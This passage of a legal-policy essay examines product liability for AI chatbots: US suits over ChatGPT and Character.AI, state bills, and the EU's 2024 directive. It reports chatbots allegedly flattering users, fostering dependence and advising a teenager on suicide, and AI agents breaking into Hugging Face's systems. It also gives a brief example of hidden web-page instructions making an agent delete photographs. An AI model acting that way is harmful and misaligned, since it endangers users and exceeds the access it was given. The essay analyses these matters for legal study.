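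The *K.G.M.* verdict suggests that classifying a platform as a product matters less than one would expect from the dispute over it. Without that classification, the jurors could still consider how the companies had designed their platforms, and they held the companies responsible. But the classification would have changed what each side had to prove. Instead of proving carelessness, a claimant under California product law can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. California's highest court established this rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. The rule could win the case for a family that knows little about how a chatbot company tests its models.

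Negligence also requires a duty of care towards the injured person, which is less certain when a user hurts somebody else. A woman suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Product liability generally protects bystanders as well as users, so classifying ChatGPT as a product might help her with the question of duty. She would still have to prove that a defect in ChatGPT contributed to the shooting.

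### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The largest group of chatbot cases is in a California state court. The best known began in August 2025, when the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on how to kill himself (Ayanian 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). Their claims include strict product liability and negligence, so they would still have a case if the court decided that ChatGPT was not a product.

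In February 2026, the San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought *Raine* and eleven other suits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal arguments the cases share. It does not decide any of them, and the official title is not a finding that ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and a bank that had brought one of the other suits opposed it. The order also put the cases on hold until they had a trial judge.

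The claimants are targeting one version of the product, GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*. In their request for coordination, the lawyers in most of the cases listed several alleged design defects:

- a memory that stored intimate personal details
- human mannerisms that suggested empathy
- excessive agreement with the user's feelings
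- a tendency to prolong conversations
- availability at any hour, which could displace human relationships

A court is unlikely to call round-the-clock availability a defect by itself, since nearly every website is available at any hour. The complaint about excessive agreement has better support, because OpenAI has admitted that an update to GPT-4o made it too flattering.

Suits are being filed faster than the courts are resolving them. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen by July, some of which also concerned Microsoft, and that the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50. The California judge was planning for litigation that could last years. Some cases are proceeding elsewhere. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026),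 a federal judge refused in April to pause a suit over two deaths because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims.

Four more families and individuals sued in San Francisco in October, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The coordinated cases had no reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

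### Was a safer design available?

The Raines argue that OpenAI already had a safer design. Their complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that OpenAI could detect dangerous conversations, stop them and flag them for human review. The Raines say the company already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

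The comparison shows that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but not that it could reliably tell which ones to interrupt. A request for the full text of a novel is fairly easy to recognise, but a person in danger may write much the same words as a worried friend, a nurse or a novelist. A safeguard sensitive enough to catch most dangerous conversations will also interrupt many harmless ones, and a court applying the risk-utility test has to weigh both effects.

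Suppose that a crisis safeguard would cost a chatbot company $20 million and prevent five deaths each year. The court values each prevented death at $13 million, which is close to the figure some US agencies use when they assess safety rules. The safeguard is then worth $65 million, far more than it costs, so leaving it out is a design defect. Now suppose that the safeguard would also interrupt two million useful conversations a year, at a loss of $30 each. This adds $60 million and brings the total cost to $80 million, which is more than the safeguard is worth, so the design without it passes the test.

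The $30 cost per interruption would be the hardest figure to establish. If it were less than $22.50, leaving out the safeguard would again be a defect. A claimant could point out that most people use the chatbot for free and can often rephrase the question. The claimant could also propose a more selective safeguard that cost the same $20 million and still prevented four deaths, but interrupted only one million conversations. Its total cost would be $50 million and its benefit $52 million, so the company would lose, even though it had been right to reject the broader version. Juries rarely do these calculations, but lawyers would argue about the same quantities.

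### Does liability ignore the benefits?

The example helps to test an objection from the policy writer Anton Leicht. In *AI Is Not A Product*, he writes that liability "doesn't take score", meaning that a company cannot escape one claim by showing that its system has helped enough other people. He adds that the same general abilities can make a model an excellent tutor for children and a useful assistant to criminals. If nobody can separate the helpful uses from the harmful ones, policymakers have to weigh them against each other, and he thinks product regulation gives them no way to do that.

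The risk-utility test does take a chatbot's benefits into account. In the example, the value of the interrupted conversations was enough to defeat the claim. Negligence law makes a similar comparison. The test excludes only the benefits that a safer design would have preserved. If the chatbot also taught a million people algebra and the safeguard would not have affected them, that benefit has no bearing on whether the company should have installed the safeguard. That seems right, since a carmaker should not be excused for bad brakes just because its cars take people to work. But if removing a dangerous ability would also remove a valuable one, the court would count that loss.

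Leicht's objection is much stronger against strict duties that lack this test. The consumer-expectations test leaves out the cost of a safer version, and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies even if the activity is worthwhile. Under such a duty, the company in the example would owe $65 million a year for the five deaths, even when the only available safeguard would do more harm than good. Suppose the chatbot earns the company $50 million a year and is worth $500 million to its users. The company would lose $15 million a year and might close a service that was, on balance, very good for the public. Manufacturers usually cover such costs by raising prices, but that is difficult when most users pay nothing.

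Leicht also draws on the policy writer Dean Ball, who has argued that strict liability encourages safer development only if developers can reduce the risk. Ball's point is a good reason for legislators to be careful about which form of liability they choose. It does not count against design-defect claims in general, because many of them already depend on whether the company could have made the product safer.

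### Misuse and causation

OpenAI answered the Raines' suit in November 2025. Its filing blamed Adam's death on his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

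Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A chair manufacturer, for example, has to expect people to stand on its chairs. OpenAI would struggle to call suicidal conversations unforeseeable today, since its own estimate implies that more than a million users have them each week. But it published that estimate in October 2025, six months after Adam died. The claimants will need to find out what OpenAI knew by April, possibly from its internal documents.

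The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT did not simply push a vulnerable boy towards suicide, but also that it repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation, which is close to the defect the Raines allege. A jury would have to decide whether it was reasonable to keep giving the same advice after it had failed so many times.

Causation is likely to be hard to prove in all of these cases. A claimant in California does not have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, and it is generally enough that the defect was a substantial factor. But courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions. A history of suicidal thoughts also makes it harder to know what would have happened without the chatbot. Even people close to the user can be mistaken about the cause. Sewell Setzer's therapist,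 who did not know about Character.AI, blamed social media for his problems.

A claimant will probably do better with a narrow account of causation than a broad one. Proving that months of conversation made someone suicidal is very hard. It may be easier to show that on a particular evening the user described a plan, the system detected it, and a message to a parent could have brought help in time.

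### Free speech

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. In its motion to dismiss, quoted in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, the company argued that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over harmful speech, including speech that had allegedly led a minor to suicide. In one well-known precedent, a California appeals court in 1988 rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. But a chatbot, unlike a recorded song, writes its replies for one person and can draw on that person's previous messages.

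Civil liberties groups are worried about much more than companion apps. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two digital rights groups, have also raised the speech objection. If AI output had no constitutional protection, a state could forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or criticise its governor.

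Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted part of the defence. She held that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, just as a beer seller had once been allowed to defend the rights of its young male customers. The chatbot has no rights of its own, because it is not a person. But the company had to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court had protected under the First Amendment because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway replied that the company had to show how the two were alike.

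She therefore wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage". The ruling did not go as far as Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, who argue that AI output is not protected speech because it lacks the human intention that expression requires. The law professor Eric Goldman found the ruling's reasoning odd in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He was unsure what role Character Technologies had under the First Amendment, since it was neither the listener nor, apparently, the publisher. He also thought the judge was clearly uncomfortable with the question.

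The argument about human intention has a weakness, because people have a right to read and hear things, and a user's interest in an answer about abortion law does not depend on whether a person wrote it. Garcia's other reply is safer. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports her argument that her claims concerned features such as age checks and filters, which would not alter the speech that the company wanted to protect. This reply works well for age checks, time limits and alerts to parents. It works less well for flattery or declarations of love, because the only remedy is to change what the chatbot writes. Complaints about flattery and declarations of love are among the most serious in the ChatGPT cases, so the speech defence could still defeat an important part of those cases.

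### Section 230

Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because it covers only other people's words, and a chatbot like ChatGPT composes its own answers. It may matter more when a chatbot repeats text from a website or plays a character that a user created. But Garcia alleged that even Character.AI's custom characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, and less on the user's description.

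Companies have had mixed success with Section 230 defenses even on social media, where users write most of the content. Courts increasingly agree that the law does not automatically protect a platform's design choices, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), although the Supreme Court has not settled its limits. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit over TikTok's allegedly addictive features, as Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026) reported.

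A chatbot company also can't easily combine this defence with a First Amendment one. It would have to present the chatbot's words as somebody else's to use Section 230 and as its own to claim free speech for itself. It can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did, but that doesn't bring the words under Section 230.

### The suits by state attorneys general

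On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. Their main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and especially parents, by saying its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). One example is the age rating of its app, which OpenAI presented as suitable for children of 12 or 13.

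This approach avoids many of the problems the families face. Consumer protection laws generally cover misleading claims about services as well as goods, so the states may not need to show that ChatGPT is a product. They can often win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Section 230 gives little protection to a company sued over its own marketing, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

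The weakness of a deception case is that it depends on what the company promised. OpenAI could answer part of it by making more modest claims without changing ChatGPT. But the states' accusations go beyond advertising to include using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and collecting children's data without proper consent. The states also complain about AI agents that act against their users' wishes, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

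The attorneys general made many of the same accusations against Meta, which settled in August. OpenAI may decide to settle too, especially as Florida brought a similar suit in June. If OpenAI contests the suits, courts in nine states will apply nine different sets of laws to much the same evidence, and they could easily disagree.

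## Bills that would define AI as a product

A legislature can settle in one sentence whether a chatbot is a product, a question the courts in San Francisco have not yet decided. The rest of the bill is harder to write because it must specify which companies are liable, what an injured person must prove and which injuries count.

Three American proposals answer these questions differently. Durbin and Hawley's *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a federal right to sue over AI systems. A5607, a bill in the New Jersey Assembly, covers only chatbots and takes much of its wording from a template, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* by Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026). The Future of Life Institute's template for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), covers the most capable general models.

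| | AI LEAD Act | A5607 and its template | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Almost any AI system | Any chatbot | General models capable of serious harm |
| Who pays | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Anyone who makes or offers the chatbot | The developer, plus distributors and deployers that helped cause the harm |
| Standard of fault | Negligence, a broken promise, or strict liability for a defect | Liability despite all reasonable care | The state's existing tests for a defect |
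| Who may sue | Individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general | Injured users, and public authorities for breaches of the bill | Anyone whom state product law allows to sue |
| Which harms count | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional | Any injury to a user | Whatever state product law covers |

### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act defines an AI system so broadly that it would cover a bank's credit-scoring program as well as ChatGPT. A claimant could hold the developer liable on four grounds. The first two are forms of negligence, careless design and careless warnings. The third applies if the product fails to match an express promise about what it does. The fourth is strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if the person was misusing it, as long as the developer could have foreseen the misuse.

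In a design case, the claimant would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, the demanding rule that few American courts have adopted, according to Sharkey. The bill makes an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable". It also applies the rule to negligence claims, and it is unclear whether a claimant could avoid the rule by suing in strict liability instead.

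Other parts of the bill help the claimant. A court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, without evidence of a specific flaw. A product that broke a safety law would automatically count as defective, but obeying the law would not be a complete defence. Courts would also presume that a danger was not obvious to anyone under 18.

The bill's list of harms goes well beyond ordinary product law. It includes damage to reputation, so someone in Robby Starbuck's position could use the bill. It also includes emotional distress and any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The list of people who may sue names individuals but not companies, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

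The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a way to protect children. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists endorsements from the trial lawyers' association and several parents' groups. Durbin and Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee the same day. PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, lists no later action. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

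### New Jersey's chatbot bill

Three advocacy groups wrote the template for A5607: the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's issues. Its definition of a chatbot covers any automated system that simulates conversation, including an airline's customer service bot as well as a companion app. Anyone who makes a chatbot available would be a "chatbot provider", including the airline.

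Under the liability clause, a provider has a duty to ensure that its chatbot does not cause injury, and must pay for any injury the chatbot causes a user even if the provider took all reasonable care. A5607 adopts the same standard, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026).

The template's clause doesn't mention a defect. Suppose a chatbot had passed every available test and nobody knew of a safer design, but it gave a user advice that injured him. A design claim under the AI LEAD Act would probably fail, but the provider would be liable under the template's wording. Winters and colleagues compare chatbots to a charger that starts a fire, but the charger's owner would have to prove that it was defective. A court might read the clause more narrowly, because the next line defines chatbots as products in product liability actions, which normally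 require a defect.

The clause also protects only users. A bystander, such as someone shot by a gunman encouraged by a chatbot, would have to bring an ordinary product claim. Defining chatbots as products would at least make that claim easier to start.

Most of A5607 concerns privacy. It would stop providers from selling chat logs, restrict the use of those logs in advertising, and generally limit their storage to two years. Each violation would carry a $5,000 penalty, and users could sue over some violations for their actual losses or $5,000, whichever was greater. Like the template's January 2026 version, A5607 would require providers to assess the risks to users every month. The template's June version is more specific about children, and would make providers switch off, for users under 18, any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, compulsive use, suicide attempts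 or similar harm.

A committee of the New Jersey Assembly approved the bill on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention. Paul Kanitra, the Republican who abstained, compared the bill's supporters to cavemen trying to stamp out fire, according to Pizarro (2026), in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*. One Democrat voted yes with reservations, and members were unsure how far the bill would reach geographically. In mid-November the bill was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, and it still had to pass both chambers and go to Governor Mikie Sherrill.

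### A product bill from a group worried about catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute published its template on 24 July 2026. According to a one-page summary, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), the template covers only models whose training used 10^26 computing operations. Only very large training runs reach that figure, and the summary says startups need not worry.

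The bill itself reaches further, because it counts a company as a frontier developer if the company has exceeded 10^26 operations or if it develops or controls a "frontier AI model". A model meets that definition if it can handle at least two kinds of mental task, such as language and reasoning, and could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure without meaningful human control. If a small companion app ran its own model, that model might qualify. The bill also puts the 10^26 figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own.

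The bill Tsalidis wrote for the Institute keeps each state's existing tests for a defect and adds factors for courts to consider. One is whether a person could realistically have stopped the system in time. A stop button would not be enough to clear the developer if the system works too fast for anyone to use it. Courts would also consider how thoroughly and independently the developer tested the model, and how well the developer protected it against misuse and theft.

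The bill also reflects the Institute's concern with catastrophic risk. The Institute argues in its summary that developers alone control the design and testing that determine whether a model will drive a child to suicide or help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The AI LEAD Act is endorsed by Encode AI, which co-sponsored a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Product liability therefore has support from some people who fear catastrophe as well as from consumer advocates.

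The Institute also published a companion template, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), for disasters such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. It would declare the development of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims could recover from the developer without proving a defect. Deployers would be exempt. The separate bill suggests that the Institute may not think ordinary defect claims are enough for disasters.

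### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chatbot built on a large developer's model. The chatbot tells a customer to take ten times the correct dose of a drug, and she ends up in hospital.

Under the AI LEAD Act, a customer harmed by a pharmacy's AI model would mainly sue the model's developer. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the court would have to release the pharmacy from the case on request, unless the pharmacy had changed the model in a way the developer did not expect or had deliberately misused it. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the pharmacy would take its place, which protects the customer. But a pharmacy that carelessly left out a simple check on doses might escape liability under the bill, even if that check was the cheapest way to prevent the accident. The customer would then have to rely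 on state negligence law.

Under the New Jersey approach, both companies would be chatbot providers, and she could sue either. The template has no rule for how they should share the cost, so their contract could decide it. A large developer will usually have more power over the terms than its customers have.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the developer and the pharmacy would be jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and both had contributed to the harm. This usually means that a customer awarded $1 million can collect all of it from either company. If the developer was 70 percent responsible and the pharmacy paid everything, the pharmacy could recover $700,000 from the developer. A contract requiring the pharmacy to cover the developer's liability would be void.

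The developer could avoid liability by proving that someone else altered the model in an unforeseeable way and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense would not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular job, or changes that the developer should have known would become possible once the model was released. The second exclusion would expose developers of open models the most, because they know that some users will remove the safeguards.

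### How weak rules can backfire

All three designs make the developer liable in at least some cases. A different approach is to regulate only the companies that deploy AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to examine what might happen under that approach.

Their model has a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either walks away, both earn nothing. Otherwise, they sell the finished system and split the revenue.

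A simplified example shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose safety is the only thing that matters, each point of safety brings in $200,000, and two companies have agreed to split the revenue equally. Each point a company adds costs more than the last, and its total cost is $10,000 times the square of the number of points it adds. Without regulation, each company adds five points. The system reaches 10 points, and each company receives $1 million, spends $250,000 and keeps $750,000.

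Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a system with at least eight safety points. This lowers safety from 10 points to eight, because the developer can now invest nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist do the work. The specialist adds eight points at a cost of $640,000, receives $800,000 and keeps $160,000, which is still better than walking away. The developer keeps its whole $800,000 share, more than it earned before.

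A floor of seven points would have changed nothing, because the developer's share would have fallen to $700,000 and the developer would have preferred to keep investing. A floor of 12 would have raised safety. A rule does harm when it is strict enough for the developer to exploit but weaker than what the companies would have done without it.

The regulator can do better by regulating both companies. If it requires six points from the developer and 12 from the finished system, each company adds six points, spends $360,000 and keeps $840,000. The system is safer and both companies earn more than without regulation, because each benefits when the other invests and the rules stop either from cutting back.

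Laufer and colleagues found that a rule could backfire under a wide range of assumptions, as long as the developer would have invested something in safety without regulation and the specialist would have made a profit. In one simulation with three specialists, a rule aimed only at the specialists made two of the three finished systems less safe.

The first condition may not hold for flattering chatbots. Users seem to like them, so the developer may have no investment in honesty to cut. The model also concerns minimum standards that a regulator enforces perfectly, and lawsuits are more complicated than that. Still, the model is a useful warning to people who want to regulate only the use of AI, because a mild duty on deployers could give developers an excuse to do less.

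### Strict liability for unpredictable systems

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, thinks strict liability helps only if developers can reduce the risk, which is difficult with systems they cannot fully predict. Developers don't write a language model's answers in advance, and they cannot test everything that hundreds of millions of users might ask. If a developer could not have prevented a harmful answer, making it pay for the harm would not prevent similar answers in the future.

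NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, made a similar complaint about an Illinois bill with the same liability clause as the People-First template. It called the clause "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms" and argued that providers should be liable only for negligence or fraud.

One reply is that a developer can control a risk without predicting each accident. Railways cannot predict which crossing will have the next collision, but they can build barriers. OpenAI couldn't have listed GPT-5's bad answers in advance, yet its own tests showed a large improvement between versions. A company with no safer design available can still delay a release, bar children from using the product or withdraw it. Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1980 that strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people undertake as well as how carefully they do it.

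The drawback, as with the crisis safeguard, is that a company might withdraw a free service that does more good than harm.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) defends strict liability for catastrophes on different grounds. It argues that victims can't prove negligence or a defect when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence. But the Institute's own product bill contains another way to solve that problem. Developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and if the records were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer.

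Ball's objection is therefore strongest against the New Jersey bill and the Institute's catastrophe bill, which do not require proof of a defect, and weaker against the AI LEAD Act. The AI LEAD Act treats "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design, so a developer would not be excused just because it did not expect a behavior, but the claimant would usually still have to show that a better design was possible.

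### Inexpert judges and fifty sets of rules

AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that neither courts nor state governments are ready to set the rules. Judges without technical training could make decisions that shape the whole industry before anyone has agreed on what good safety practice looks like, and state officials may lack the expertise to enforce their own laws. The article counts more than 1,000 AI bills under consideration, most of them in the states, and warns that companies would have to hire more lawyers with each new law, which large developers could afford more easily than small ones.

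Judges already decide cases about aircraft and medicines with the help of expert witnesses, so their lack of technical training is not a problem specific to AI. The lack of agreed standards is more serious. The AI LEAD Act would treat breaking a safety law as proof of a defect, but that provision will do little while few safety laws for AI exist. The Institute's list of factors gives judges some guidance but does not specify how much testing is enough.

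Ross Barnes, an AI consultant whom Giella quotes, expects companies to build to the strictest state's standard, as he says they have done with other products. This is plausible for a rule about warnings or stored chats, because a company can apply the strictest version everywhere. It is less plausible for a clause like New Jersey's, which imposes a duty to cause no injury at all. No design can satisfy that duty, so a company can only set money aside for claims.

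Carmakers already operate under product liability laws that differ between states. The AI LEAD Act would do little for companies that want a single national rule, because it overrides only state laws that conflict with it and lets states adopt stronger protections. California could probably keep its rule that a company must justify its design once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury.

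### "It acted on its own"

Another objection is that an autonomous AI agent breaks the chain of responsibility between a company and an injury. Courts sometimes excuse a defendant when someone else's unforeseeable act was the real cause. A developer could argue that its agent's decision was such an act, since no one at the company made or wanted it.

Tsalidis rules out shifting responsibility to the model. The Institute's bill states that a model is not a legal person, and that it is never a defence that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or with apparent intent. A developer would be in the same position as Air Canada, which tried and failed to pass responsibility to its chatbot. The developer still wouldn't be liable for everything its agent does, because the claimant would need to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

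Rhode Island's S0358, a 2025 bill, would have made developers liable when an AI injured someone who wasn't using it, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. According to AI Frontiers, it also included a rebuttable presumption that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim required, so the claimant would not have had to argue about what a machine can intend. This is almost the opposite of the product bills' approach, because the court would judge the AI's conduct as if it were a person's instead of deciding whether the company built a safe product.

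### The White House and the Senate

The White House wants less liability at the state level. An executive order in December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the order did not address product liability and disclaimed any intent to override state child safety laws.

In March 2026 the White House went further, with a framework for a national AI law that would bar states from holding developers liable for a third party's unlawful use of their models. Preemption of this kind requires an act of Congress. An earlier attempt failed in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on many state AI laws but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

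The framework should leave the Raines' case largely unaffected, because they allege that ChatGPT itself harmed their son, not that a third party used it to break the law. A claim by victims of a fraud or a shooting would be at much greater risk, as would the Institute's provisions on whether a developer guarded against foreseeable misuse. If states responded by placing mild duties on deployers instead, the result would be close to the arrangement that Laufer and colleagues found could backfire.

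Some senators have since pushed in the other direction. On 30 September 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summed up his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The law professor Paul Ohm told the senators that existing laws might offer some remedies. The senators disagreed over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead.

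The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order against further intrusions, not damages. OpenAI says the suit has no merit but accepts that the breach was serious. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to rely on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, consumer protection rules or a new law. The federal Act is difficult to apply because it generally requires intentional access, and it may be impossible to find a person who intended what an agent did.

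None of the three bills fits this attack well. The AI LEAD Act gives individuals a right to sue, but Hugging Face is a company. The New Jersey clause would not help because Hugging Face was not a user of the agents that broke in. The Institute's bill would stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, but state product law often excludes purely financial losses.

Hawley has therefore turned to a separate bill with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported the day after the hearing that the two senators had introduced it. The bill would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under criminal as well as civil law. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

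## How the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to AI

The European Union has already adopted the kind of law that American legislators are still debating. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, and its definition of a product includes software. It replaces a 1985 directive that left the status of software in dispute. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass national laws implementing the new directive. Those laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it gives member states a choice.

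### Software but not information

A chatbot is a product under the directive whether people install it or open it in a browser, and whether or not they pay for it. The recitals, the explanatory notes before the binding articles, give AI systems as an example of software and treat their providers as manufacturers. Character Technologies' argument that an app is not a tangible good would therefore fail in Europe.

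Information is not a product, however, so the directive does not apply to the content of an e-book or a media file. In 2021, the EU's highest court took the same view of an Austrian newspaper column that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a painful reaction but had no product liability claim against the publisher.

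A company could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. This defence would be stronger against someone who received one wrong fact, such as a wrong dose, than against someone who complains that the chatbot's design flatters users and prolongs conversations. But the person who received the wrong fact could reply that a chatbot's answer comes from running software, unlike the horseradish column, which a person wrote, and that the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution".

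Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who posts an open-source model online is not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

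It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a large company gives away a model to attract customers to its other services. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, considers a similar question about free tools on a company's website. He suspects that the business setting matters more than the price, but isn't sure. Some models that companies call "open" may not qualify anyway, because their licences restrict use, changes or redistribution, and the exemption is for software that allows all three freely.

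### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It protects bystanders as well as users, unlike the liability clause in the New Jersey bill.

Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, a doctor must have certified the damage, and it must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. This would include a depressive or psychotic disorder but not loneliness or distress. The directive is narrower here than the AI LEAD Act, which would cover emotional distress.

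Compensation includes all material losses that follow from the harm, such as lost income and medical bills. It also includes pain and suffering if national law allows. Januschewsky notes that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage.

Consumer groups can sue on behalf of many people where national or EU law permits it. An insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment can take over the patient's claim for that cost. This may matter a lot for chatbots, because a health insurer handles claims from many patients and can afford expert witnesses.

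### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but the court asks what the public at large may reasonably demand, not what a particular user expected. The directive does not require the claimant to show a reasonable alternative design, whereas the AI LEAD Act usually would. Evidence of one will probably still help. In a 2009 case about airbags that had opened without a collision, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered whether a safer design had been possible and reasonable.

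The court must consider all the circumstances when deciding whether a product is defective. The directive lists several that are important for AI, including the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Under the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The European Parliament and Council therefore did not accept Dean Ball's objection to strict liability for unpredictable systems, although a claimant must still prove a defect.

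The court also considers how people can be expected to use the product, including careless use and the behaviour of children. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A disclaimer under every reply that AI makes mistakes would not stop a court from finding a chatbot defective if it routinely encourages delusions.

Poor cybersecurity can be a defect too. Suppose a criminal hides instructions in a web page, and an AI agent reads the page, follows the instructions, and deletes a family's photographs. If the agent was less secure than the public is entitled to expect, the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by blaming the criminal.

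The directive favours manufacturers in one respect, because a product is not defective merely because a better version exists or comes out later. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4o would therefore not by itself prove that GPT-4o was defective, though a claimant could cite it alongside other evidence.

### A case in Germany

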